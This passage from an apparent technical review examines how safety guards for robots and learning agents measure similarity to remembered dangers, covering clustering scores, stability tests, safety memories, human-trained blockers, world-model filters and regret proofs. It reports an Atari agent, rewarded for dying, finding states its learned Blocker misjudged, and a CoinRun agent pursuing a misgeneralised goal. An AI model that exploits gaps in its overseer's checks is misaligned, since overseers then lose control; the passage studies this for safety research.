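The third column is the most relevant to guards for neural networks, whose embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Such embeddings are probably harder for the scores than the benchmark data, which had at most 200 dimensions, all of them informative, and only round groups with little overlap. The benchmark also excluded cases in which no algorithm had found a reasonably good grouping. But some of the low figures may understate how well the scores perform, because the reference order was unreliable when the number of groups was fixed. In a separate test on groupings whose true order was known, most of the reference measures barely correlated with that order.

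Simpson and colleagues conclude that no score is best overall, and that the clustering algorithm affects a score's performance more than the data do. They also show that the right number of groups doesn't guarantee good groups. In one of their examples with four true groups, k-means comes closer to the true grouping when it is set to find three.

The two benchmarks are compatible, because a score can rank a few sensible groupings fairly well even if the highest-scoring grouping of all is absurd. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) lists the silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz among the indices that "work well in practice", which is defensible for comparing a few candidates. But a program that searches for the highest possible score is likely to find the lopsided groupings that Gagolewski and colleagues found.

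### Testing whether the groups are stable

Stability tests avoid having to define a good group. If the groups reflect something real, the argument goes, then clustering a second sample from the same source should give much the same result. Ulrike von Luxburg's overview *Clustering Stability* (2010) describes the usual procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsets or adding a little noise.
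2. Cluster each copy into k groups.
3. Compare the results in pairs and average the disagreement.
4. Repeat for other values of k and choose the k with the least disagreement.

One common measure of disagreement is the share of records that two clusterings put in different groups, after renaming the groups to match as well as possible. Altering the data too much destroys the groups, while altering them too little makes every clustering look stable. Disagreement tends to rise with the number of groups, k, even in data without any real groups, so some versions of the test divide it by the disagreement found in such data.

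In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál worked out what such a test measures when the samples are very large. Their results cover methods that minimise an objective, such as the total squared distance in k-means, and assume the method always finds the minimum. If only one grouping of the whole source minimises the objective, large samples all lead to nearly that grouping, and the method is stable. If a symmetry of the data turns one best grouping into another, chance differences between samples determine which one the method finds, and the method is unstable.

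Whether the best grouping is unique has little to do with whether k is right. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 form no groups, but for every k they have a unique best grouping, which cuts the range into k equal intervals. K-means is therefore stable for every k, although every k above 1 is wrong.

Another of their examples can be adapted to a robot in a corridor. Half of the robot's records are spread evenly over a loading bay, from 0 to 4 m, and half over an area of shelves, from 12 to 16 m, so the right number of groups is two. With k = 3, k-means has to cut one area in half. Both cuts are equally good, so the result is unstable, as it should be for a wrong number. But if the shelves have slightly more than half of the records, cutting the shelves is the single best solution, and with enough data the result is stable even though three is still the wrong number.

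The samples may need to be large before they reliably give the same result. By a rough calculation, if the shelves have 51 per cent of the records, two samples of 100 records differ on which area to cut nearly half the time. Samples of 10,000 still differ about 17 per cent of the time, and samples of 100,000 almost never do.

The right number of groups can be unstable too. Suppose 1 per cent of the records are near-collisions at a doorway 8 m along the corridor, and the bay and the shelves share the rest equally. There are now three kinds of record, each separated from the next by 4 m of empty corridor. Giving each kind its own group leaves an average squared distance of 1.32. K-means can reduce this to 1.06 by cutting one of the large areas roughly in half and adding the near-collisions to the nearer part. Because the corridor is symmetrical, cutting either area works equally well, so k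 = 3 is unstable.

| Groups requested | What the near-collisions share a group with | What happens with two large samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All of one area | Half the time they disagree, on 1 per cent of the records |
| 3 | Part of one area | Half the time they disagree, on about 44 per cent of the records |
| 4 | Part of one area | Half the time they disagree, on about 6 per cent of the records |
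| 5 | Nothing | They agree |

A designer comparing two groups with three would find an average disagreement of 0.5 per cent for two and 22 per cent for three, and would choose two. But the records that keep changing groups in the two-group version are the near-collisions. Because the measure counts records, a rare danger can move back and forth between groups without affecting the result much.

If one area has slightly more records than the other, the ties disappear, and for large samples every row becomes stable. With k = 3, the designer then gets the right number of groups and a stable result, but the near-collisions are still grouped with ordinary driving.

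### The defence of stability

Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby replied in a series of papers that although disagreement may shrink to zero for every k as the sample grows, it can shrink faster for some values of k than for others, and this difference is useful. Under suitable conditions, disagreement falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Multiplying it by √n then gives a quantity that doesn't vanish and usually differs between values of k.

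This quantity depends mainly on how many records lie close to the boundaries between groups. Two samples always put a boundary in slightly different places, and the records in between change groups. In the corridor without the doorway, the boundary for k = 2 runs through empty space, so no records change. For k = 3, one boundary runs through the shelves. With 100,000 records, 51 per cent of them at the shelves, about 7 records in 10,000 change groups. Even this small share is more than the zero for k = 2, so the comparison correctly selects two groups.

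von Luxburg adds that the 2006 results concern an ideal version of k-means. The real algorithm starts from random centres and improves them step by step, so it can get stuck in a solution that isn't the best. This is normally a nuisance, but here it helps. If there are two well-separated groups and the algorithm starts with three centres, one group receives two of them and usually keeps them. Which group this is depends on the random start, so repeated runs disagree, and the disagreement reveals that three is too many. For two bell-shaped groups on a line, there is a proof that the three-group result goes each way about half the time, given a suitable choice of starting centres.

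On this basis von Luxburg is "cautiously optimistic". Results tend to be stable if the number of groups is right and unstable if it is too large. If it is too small, they can be either. Stability tests are therefore better at detecting too many groups than too few, but a guard has more need to detect too few, because that forces dangerous states in with harmless ones.

The optimism also depends on conditions that records of danger may not meet. The groups have to be compact and well separated, and there should be around ten of them rather than a hundred. No thorough study had compared the many versions of the procedure. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that stability measured on a finite sample is not guaranteed to reflect the true stability without strong assumptions about where the data come from.

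Rare groups are especially easy to miss. In its simplest form, the method for choosing starting centres behind von Luxburg's argument assumes groups of similar size and discards any preliminary centre that attracts too few records. For ten groups, the cut-off is roughly 4 per cent of the data. This step is meant to remove outliers, but it would also treat near-collisions that make up 1 per cent of a log as outliers.

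Failing a stability test is still a useful warning. If a guard's groups change completely whenever an engineer leaves out a tenth of the log, nobody should rely on them. Passing is much weaker evidence that the groups are right, since the evenly spread numbers passed for every k.

### Judging a grouping by what it is for

The statistician Christian Hennig argues in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that researchers have no agreed definition of a cluster because a good clustering depends on the context and the aim. If so, there is no single true grouping for better scores to find. Hennig says researchers should instead state what kind of groups their problem requires and then look for methods that produce them. These requirements can conflict. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) gives the example of groups that have clear gaps between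 them but contain members that are very far apart, which is acceptable only in some applications. It would often be unacceptable in a guard that gives every member of a group the same label.

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, go further and argue that clustering should not be treated as a mathematical problem independent of its application. To evaluate a clustering, one has to know why the user wants it and what they will do with it afterwards. Seldin and Tishby (2009) make a similar proposal, which is to measure how much a clustering contributes to the larger task it serves. This also makes it possible to compare clusterings that came from different objectives.

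Some researchers already judge groupings by their purpose when validity scores are low or disagree. *FoodReact-AR* (2026) groups Arabic social-media posts about food insecurity by the reactions they received. The silhouette was highest for four groups and Calinski–Harabasz for three. The study used four because the three-group version merged posts that people had mocked with posts that they had grieved over, a difference it was partly about. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) reports generally low silhouettes and also counts how many accusatory phrases each clustering gathers in a single group. This count is more relevant to detection, but it would be highest if everything were in one group. The paper also reports the relative frequency of such phrases, which guards against this problem.

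A safety mechanism should treat dangerous states as dangerous without stopping the system too often. To test groupings for this, designers could set aside some labelled states, both dangerous and harmless, before choosing a representation, a metric or a number of groups. They would then build the groups from the remaining records, let the guard label the states they set aside, and count the misses and false alarms. If they can estimate the harm from each kind of error, they can choose the grouping with the least total harm. Otherwise, they can set a maximum acceptable miss rate and, among the groupings that meet it, choose the one with the fewest false alarms.

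The corridor example shows how far the guard's results can differ from a validity score. Suppose there are 10,000 records, 100 of them near-collisions, and the guard slows the robot for every record in a group that contains a near-collision. The false alarms are then the ordinary records in those groups.

| Grouping | Silhouette | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, two groups | 0.87 | 4,950 |
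| Single linkage, three groups (bay, doorway, shelves) | 0.77 | 0 |
| K-means, three groups | 0.73 | about 2,200 |
| K-means, five groups | 0.63 | 0 |

The two-group version has the highest silhouette but is the worst grouping for the guard. If the guard gave each group its majority label instead, it would miss all 100 near-collisions with this version. The five-group version has the lowest silhouette and the wrong number of groups, since it cuts both large areas in half. This does no harm, because the guard gives both halves of each area the same label.

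Counting errors can also settle the choice between the raw and the log scale, because recoding the positions doesn't change the labels. If the state at 7 is dangerous and the states at 0 and 1 are harmless, the log-scale grouping makes no errors, while the raw-scale grouping makes one miss and two false alarms. If 0 and 1 are dangerous and 7 is harmless, the raw-scale grouping is right, and the log-scale grouping makes two misses and one false alarm. A designer can also use error counts to compare groupings with rules that form no groups, such as a nearest-neighbour rule, and may find that grouping the states has no benefit.

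This test needs labelled dangers, which are scarce. Even if a guard catches all 30 of the dangerous states that its designers set aside, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, since a guard that bad would pass about one time in 20. Near-duplicates also make the result look better than it is. If ten records come from the same near-collision, the designers should either set them all aside for testing or use them all to build the guard. Otherwise, they will test the guard on an event they used to build it.

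The 30 dangers also represent only the kinds already recorded. To test the guard on a new kind, the designers can remove one kind from the records, rebuild the groups, and present the removed states as new. In the corridor, that means deleting every record from the doorway. Any rule that assigns each new state to the nearest existing group then puts a robot at 8 m with either the loading bay or the shelves. Both are labelled safe, so the rule misses all 100 near-collisions, however many groups there are. A rule that treats any state more than 3 m from every safe record as unknown would stop the robot there, because the nearest record is 4 m away.

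## Which new states does an agent that remembers danger avoid?

In the corridor, a rule that stopped the robot when it was far from all safe records detected a danger missing from those records. Researchers have tested that rule and several others on reinforcement-learning agents. Such an agent learns a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that should collect as much reward as possible over time.

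Four designs, the latest from 2022, gave these agents a memory of states that were safe or that led to harm, but defined similarity to a remembered state in very different ways. These designs are now mainly of historical interest because newer systems measure similarity inside a learned model of the robot's surroundings, though the newer systems can fail in the same ways.

### Too far from anything familiar

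PI-SRL, García and Fernández's algorithm, hands control to a safe baseline controller whenever the nearest stored case is farther than the threshold θ from the current state. It first fills its memory by imitating that controller, then explores by adding random noise to the stored actions.

The agent's ability to treat a state as unfamiliar matters for safety. When García and Fernández stored 600,000 cases from 100 simulated helicopter flights and always copied the nearest one, the helicopter kept crashing. When they used the threshold and the baseline controller, it hovered safely with fewer than 50,000 cases.

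They set θ to the average distance between one state and the next while the baseline controller runs. This needs no examples of danger, but θ then depends on how far the system moves between readings rather than on where the dangers are. Suppose the robot near the edge remembers only the safe state S, and its baseline controller drives at a steady one metre per second. If the robot reads its sensors once a second, θ is 1, and X, which is 1.80 from S, counts as unfamiliar. If it reads them every two seconds, θ is 2, so the robot treats X as familiar and goes over the edge.

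| Task | Numbers in a state | θ | Failures while exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 3 | 0.01 | None with little noise, about 79 in 500 trials with high noise |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 0.02 | More as the noise increased |
| Hovering a helicopter | 12 | 0.3 | None with low or medium noise, a few with high noise |
| Running a simulated company | 12 | 100 | None with low or medium noise, a few with high noise |

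In the car, helicopter and company tasks, the agents that never failed were not much better than the baseline. The best policies came from noisier exploration that caused some failures. In the pole task, some familiar states were initially close to states in which the pole falls, so a slightly different action could cause a failure.

The car's state consists of its two coordinates and its angle, and doesn't include how reliably it steers. When García and Fernández tripled the random steering error and turned exploration off, an agent that had previously parked without accidents kept hitting the wall. The states looked the same as before, so the agent retrieved the same actions, which were no longer safe.

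Because PI-SRL remembers safe states, it misses dangers when the radius is too large. The helicopter crashes if it tilts more than 30 degrees from its target orientation. Three of the 12 numbers that describe its state record orientation as parts of a quaternion, a standard way to represent rotations. A 30-degree tilt changes these numbers by only 0.26. If the distance uses them unscaled, as the published formula implies, a helicopter at the crash limit is within 0.3 of a level helicopter and counts as familiar. A real tilt would usually also change the speed and position, which may be why crashes were rare.

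### A few steps from disaster

Distance can also be measured in time. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) defines a danger state as one fewer than k steps from a catastrophe. The paper studies deep Q-networks, agents that use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Once such an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of that catastrophe disappear from its recent experience, so the agent can forget the danger and repeat the mistake.

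Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, with a memory that keeps its danger states. After each catastrophe, the last k states go into the danger memory and the earlier ones into the safe memory. The fear model learns to tell the two apart, and its output F(s) is the estimated probability that state s is dangerous. When the agent updates its estimate for an action, it aims for

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

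Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The formula leaves out the discount factor. The designers choose k, and training determines which new states the fear model treats like remembered ones, without anyone specifying a distance between them.

In Adventure Seeker, a game in which the player must not walk off a hill, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs when the radius k was 5. A short radius was unreliable for balancing a pole. Some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a k of 20, and these agents did far better than ordinary ones.

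For example, the robot near the edge needs 2.5 m to stop from 2.0 m/s, and at that speed it covers that distance in 1.25 seconds. If it acts ten times a second, a k of 5 marks only the last metre before the edge as dangerous, and the robot can't stop within a metre. It needs a k of at least 13 to cover the full stopping distance.

A larger k can label harmless states as dangerous, because some states 20 steps before a crash were harmless until the agent made a later mistake. Lipton and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy visits the danger zone. Widening the zone can only increase ε. With a k of 5, their agents scored higher in all three Atari games tested, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as before.

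The fear model can also learn to ignore information that matters. In the pole task, the agent can fail by dropping the pole or by running the cart off the track. If it has only dropped the pole, the examples in its danger memory do little to train the network to use the cart's position. The network may then rate a state as safe because the pole is upright, even when the cart is near the end of the track.

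### Learning from a person who intervenes

Both designs need somebody to supply safe behaviour or let the agent crash. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person instead watched an agent play Atari games and blocked every catastrophic action. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. It blocks an action when its output exceeds a threshold, which the designers can start low and raise until the agent can learn the game.

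In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. The Pong Blocker worked equally well on agents with other designs, including an agent that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was dying on the first level, usually by touching the pursuing Coyote, but an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. An early Blocker worked well at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, and the death rate became almost as high as it was without oversight. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the Blocker failed there because the position looked unlike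 the others.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight. The earlier failure still illustrates a general problem. The agent had an incentive to die, so its ordinary exploration became a search for states that the Blocker wrongly treated as safe. A test on randomly chosen states would probably have missed them.

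The Blocker's input was one colour image and the proposed action. A single image doesn't show which way the Coyote is moving, so two scenes with different dangers can look identical. The design also covers only imminent danger, because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. In ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the loss, so a Blocker trained to recognise imminent danger would act too late.

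Recording more dangers takes a lot of human time. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame and saw one catastrophe in every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

### Exactly the same mistake

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes ShieldPPO, an agent that keeps a table of catastrophic mistakes and never repeats one. It counts a mistake as the same only if both the state and the action are identical, which amounts to a similarity radius of zero.

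If the labels are correct and different situations have different representations, the table never blocks a harmless action. Several agents can also share one table. But Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that the table would be useless in a continuous environment, where states almost never recur exactly. If a robot fell after driving at 2.0 m/s from 2.0 m away, the table would not stop it from driving at the same speed from 1.99 m away.

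The test environment was a grid in which some tiles may be covered with lava. The agent can't see the lava but receives a code for the current layout. The code is designed to prevent generalisation between layouts, so that each one stands for a different type of accident. When a single agent learned alone, only ShieldPPO found the best route, and every other method repeated a mistake within 200 episodes. PPO, the standard algorithm that ShieldPPO extends, mostly learned to stand still. Ten agents that shared a table found the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

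Even with a radius of zero, which states count as a match depends on how they are represented. There are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible lava layouts, too many for each to have its own code, so all the very rare ones share a single code. If a move is fatal in one of these rare layouts, the table also blocks that move in the others, where it may be harmless. Among layouts with their own codes, the table doesn't apply a danger learned in one to another, so the agent must make each mistake once. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table with a trained classifier, which could recognise some new mistakes but would also sometimes block safe actions.

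### A radius based on past errors

A more recent method chooses the radius to meet a target miss rate. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a drone and stops each flight when it becomes unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at that moment and later raises an alarm whenever the drone's state comes within a radius r of a stored one.

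To find r, the system measures the distance from each stored error to the nearest other one and sorts these distances. With 25 errors and a target of at most 20 per cent misses, it sets r to the 21st smallest. If the next error comes from the same source as the stored ones, its distance to the nearest stored error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so on average the system misses at most 20 per cent of unsafe flights.

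This guarantee holds for any distance function. If an engineer converts one measurement to decimetres and recalculates r, the limit on misses still applies, but the number of false alarms can change a great deal. Feldman and colleagues compared the distance to the nearest unsafe state, the distance to the nearest safe state, and the difference between the two. All three met the guarantee in simulated flights, and the difference gave the fewest false alarms. Using only the distance to the nearest safe state, as PI-SRL does, worked poorly because a flight that started somewhere new could set off an alarm immediately.

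In one test, a drone that had crashed in 52 per cent of its demonstration flights made 50 flights with the warning system without a collision. Its state was nine numbers for its position, angles and velocity, and did not include the four obstacles. Because the obstacles never moved, the positions of past errors could indicate where they were. If somebody moved an obstacle, the system would warn about the empty space where it used to be and could miss it in its new position. The guarantee wouldn't cover this case, because the new errors would not come from the same source as the past ones.

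### The coin that the agent ignored

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar state can also ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

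Trinh and colleagues first let the original agent ask for help from a second agent, trained on the test levels, when it was uncertain about its next action, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. Help improved the original agent's results at every frequency of asking they tried. But the agent usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin in the middle of a level.

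They then tried Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to place familiar inputs close to a central point and treats inputs far from it as likely to be unusual. It worked better on the agent's internal representation than on the raw images. The requests came throughout the level but had no apparent connection with the coin, and the results were about as good as those from asking at random moments.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. Both did much better than all the other methods but used different cues.

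| Input to the controller | Asked for help when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second controller tended to ask for help near ledges, where the coin often was. This suggests that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. The evidence is indirect, because ledges might have been an easier cue to learn. Trying to read the coin's position from the representation would be a more convincing test. If the coin is missing, no threshold on that representation can make the agent ask for help when it sees one.

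### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Many recent safety filters for robots use a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how each action will change it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced such a filter. A classifier marks some latents as failures, and the system uses the world model's predictions to estimate which other latents lead unavoidably to failure. This estimate of whether the robot can still escape replaces the fixed number of steps used in intrinsic fear. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid with an image, and the filter treats sufficiently similar latents as failures.

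These estimates are only as accurate as the predictions they use. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that world models can predict false outcomes in unfamiliar situations. Filters that rely on these predictions then underestimate the danger and can miss even known types of failure. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates the model's errors while the robot is running and prepares for the worst outcome consistent with them. This improved safety in simulation and on real robots, but the method has no formal guarantee.

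A filter can also fail because its sensors don't record the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials with colour and infrared cameras, but failed in 85 per cent of trials with only a colour camera.

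Ordinary accuracy figures can hide such a gap. A simple classifier using the colour images correctly judged whether the wax was too hot 87 per cent of the time, partly because most images showed safe wax. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed 22 per cent of the uncertainty about overheating, while the infrared images removed 80 per cent.

In their second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The colour camera could detect a spill after it happened but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. The model had put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the model made this mistake only once. An infrared or touch sensor that is available only during training can still help shape the representation, though the resulting filter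 is more cautious.

A world model may discard information about a danger that is visible in the camera images. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied a simulated ball rolling through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. They used k-means to divide the world model's latents into 100 groups, and sorted the actions into nine bins. Each combination of a group and a bin is a cell. They measured the overlap, which is the share of safe moves that fall in the same cell as a dangerous one.

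A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject a dangerous move only by also rejecting every safe move in the same cell. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe moves that such a filter must reject to block all the recorded dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues compared the original world model, a version that also learned to predict safety labels, and a separate network trained only on those labels. They also trained a classifier on each representation that could make different decisions within a cell, and set its threshold to let through about 2 per cent of dangerous moves.

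| Representation | Overlap | Block collisions let through | Safe moves refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original world model | 96–97% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The third column gives the share of moves made dangerous by the block that each classifier accepted. All three classifiers accepted about 2 per cent of dangerous moves overall, so the total miss rate didn't show the much higher one for the block. With the original world model, the classifier couldn't tell the two scenes apart in any of 600 pairs that differed only in the position of the block. With the separate network, it judged both scenes correctly in 86 per cent of the pairs.

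Using smaller cells reduced the overlap less than using a better representation. With 200 groups of latents, the overlap for the original world model was still 84 to 86 per cent, while the separate network had only 52 to 54 per cent with 50 groups. With the separate network's filter, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision with the block fell from 11 to 1 per cent. But 6 per cent of runs with this filter ended against a wall, compared with 1 per cent with the original world model's filter.

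These results come from one maze and one world model. The separate network also had an advantage that a designer can't count on, because its labels included collisions with the block. If the block had never caused a recorded collision, the labels would not have trained the network to represent it.

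## How far do proofs of safety depend on the assumed similarity?

Some researchers use mathematical proof to guard against dangers that have no labels yet. A proof can cover unrecorded situations only if one of its assumptions connects them to recorded ones, usually by limiting how much the danger can change per unit of distance. If that limit doesn't hold for the distances the system computes, even a valid proof may give no protection. This problem arises both in the theory of agents that ask for help and in a popular method for tuning machines safely.

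### An agent that can ask a mentor

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that meets one situation after another and each time either acts or asks a mentor what to do. An action's payoff is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, defined as any harm that nobody can repair. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Even a one-in-a-million risk per step leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps.

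The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

To apply old advice to new situations, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a in situation x, and π(x) the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

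|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

Under this inequality, the difference in payoff between doing what the mentor would do in x and doing what the mentor did in x′ is at most a constant, L, times the Euclidean distance between the two situations. Copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation can therefore reduce the payoff only slightly.

Suppose the robot near the edge moves at 2.0 m/s, needs 2.5 m to stop, and decides once a second whether to drive on or brake. Driving on for another second is safe if the edge is at least 4.5 m away and fatal if it is any closer. A mentor who knows this drives on at 4.50 m and brakes at 4.49 m. If the robot drives on at 4.49 m because the mentor did at 4.50 m, the payoff falls from 1 to 0 over one centimetre, so L would have to be at least 100 per metre. Pairs of distances closer together on either side of the threshold would need an even larger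 L, so no finite value works.

If the stopping distance varies at random between 2 and 3 m, with every value equally likely, the assumption becomes reasonable. The risk of driving on then rises gradually, from 0 at 5 m to 1 at 4 m. For a mentor who brakes at any distance under 5 m, L can be 1 per metre.

### Why rare questions are not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question shrinks to zero, then in the worst case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. This holds even if the situations are random points between 0 and 1, and the agent knows L and all the points in advance.

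The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections and gives the agent two possible actions. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky. Which one is safe varies independently from section to section, so advice about one section gives no information about the next. The risky action's payoff is 1 at both ends of the section and dips in the middle, as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are equally safe at the boundaries, the safe action can change there without breaking the assumption.

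The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about every one. With as many sections as steps, the dips are so shallow that, when L is 1, even an agent that is always wrong has more than a 60 per cent chance of surviving.

For example, suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 90 per cent of the sections and can only guess there, so it chooses the risky action about 450,000 times. Each of these choices carries an average risk of catastrophe of 0.000025, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about one in 77,000.

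### How the agent decides when to ask

The construction works only if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. In one version of the theorem, the class has a finite VC dimension, which means that its policies cannot produce every combination of actions beyond a certain number of situations. That version also requires that the situations are not too concentrated in any small region.

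Their algorithm keeps a weight for each of a finite set of policies that approximates the class. At each step, it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and notes the action that this policy proposes.
3. It searches its stored situations for those in which the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the nearest.
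4. If that situation is farther away than ε^(1/n), it asks the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

Here n is the number of dimensions of the representation, and ε is a small number that depends on n and T. The comparison uses only situations with the same action, because a stored case of braking is no evidence that driving on is safe.

The algorithm's weights limit the number of wrong actions to roughly Tε, and its radius keeps the loss from each one below L·ε^(1/n). Regret is at most the product of these two bounds. A smaller ε reduces both but makes the algorithm ask more questions. Plaut and colleagues balance regret against the number of questions by setting ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)). The radius is then T^(−2/(2n+1)), and regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)).

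The results of these formulas depend heavily on the number of dimensions. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give the values below. The last row uses the number of dimensions in the shortest embedding from Kadadekar's test of language-model filters.

| Dimensions | Radius | Wrong actions | Regret factor | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
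| 10 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 384 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 990,000 |

Regret can't exceed 1, so a factor of 0.98 guarantees almost nothing, even though the agent may ask the mentor at nearly every step. With ten dimensions, the factor falls to 0.06 only after about 10^25 steps. The full bound also multiplies this factor by L, by the complexity of the policy class and by the logarithm of T. That logarithm is about 14 for a million steps, so even the two-dimensional figure rises to nearly 0.9. The theorem describes the very long run, so it doesn't certify an agent that makes a million decisions.

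### The radius has no units

The radius depends only on the number of steps, T, and the number of dimensions, n. With two dimensions and a million steps, it is 0.004 whatever unit the representation uses. Suppose the robot's memory holds a situation in which the robot was 6 m from the edge, moving at 2.0 m/s, and the mentor drove on. The robot is now 3 m from the edge at the same speed and has to brake at once, but its current policy proposes driving on.

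If the robot records distances in metres, the stored situation is 3 away, far outside the radius, so the robot asks. If it records them in kilometres, the stored situation is 0.003 away, so the robot treats its current situation as familiar and drives over the edge.

The theorem still holds when distance is measured in kilometres. A danger that changes by 1 per metre changes by 1,000 per kilometre, so L is 1,000 times larger and the bound on regret is far above 1. But the algorithm never uses L, so it can't detect that its radius has become too large.

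Stretching the representation has the opposite effect. Multiplying all the coordinates by c divides L by c, but it multiplies one term in the bound on the number of questions by c^n. This term comes from the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the region where the situations lie, and that number is proportional to the nth power of the region's diameter. With ten dimensions, doubling every coordinate multiplies the term by 1,024, and converting metres to decimetres multiplies it by ten billion. The agent can ask at most once per step, so a bound that large doesn't rule out asking at every step.

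### Does the agent need to know which embedding to use?

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is "agnostic to feature embedding". Some embedding has to satisfy local generalization, but the agent doesn't need to know which one, because it uses the situations only to compute the distance to a nearest neighbour.

This is true of the program but does not help its designer much. The designer still has to obtain the distances, and the proof works only if they are distances in an embedding that satisfies the assumption. The designer also has to know the embedding's number of dimensions, n, because it appears in the formula for the radius.

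Assuming only that a suitable embedding exists is also too weak. For any finite list of situations with different representations, local generalization holds if L is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two representations, because payoffs differ by at most 1. The assumption is useful only if L is small, which depends entirely on the embedding. If two situations that need different actions have identical representations, no L works. This may have been the problem in the CoinRun study, where the agent's internal representation apparently didn't include the coin.

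Plaut and colleagues reply that the distance could be modelled as the score from an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rates how much an input differs from a model's training data. Many such detectors exist, and using one would mean the designer didn't have to build the embedding. But the proof requires more than a ranking of inputs by unfamiliarity. It multiplies the distance by L to limit the harm from a mistake, so equal steps in the score must correspond to roughly equal changes in risk. It also requires the distance to the stored cases with one particular action, whereas an ordinary detector compares an input with all the training data.

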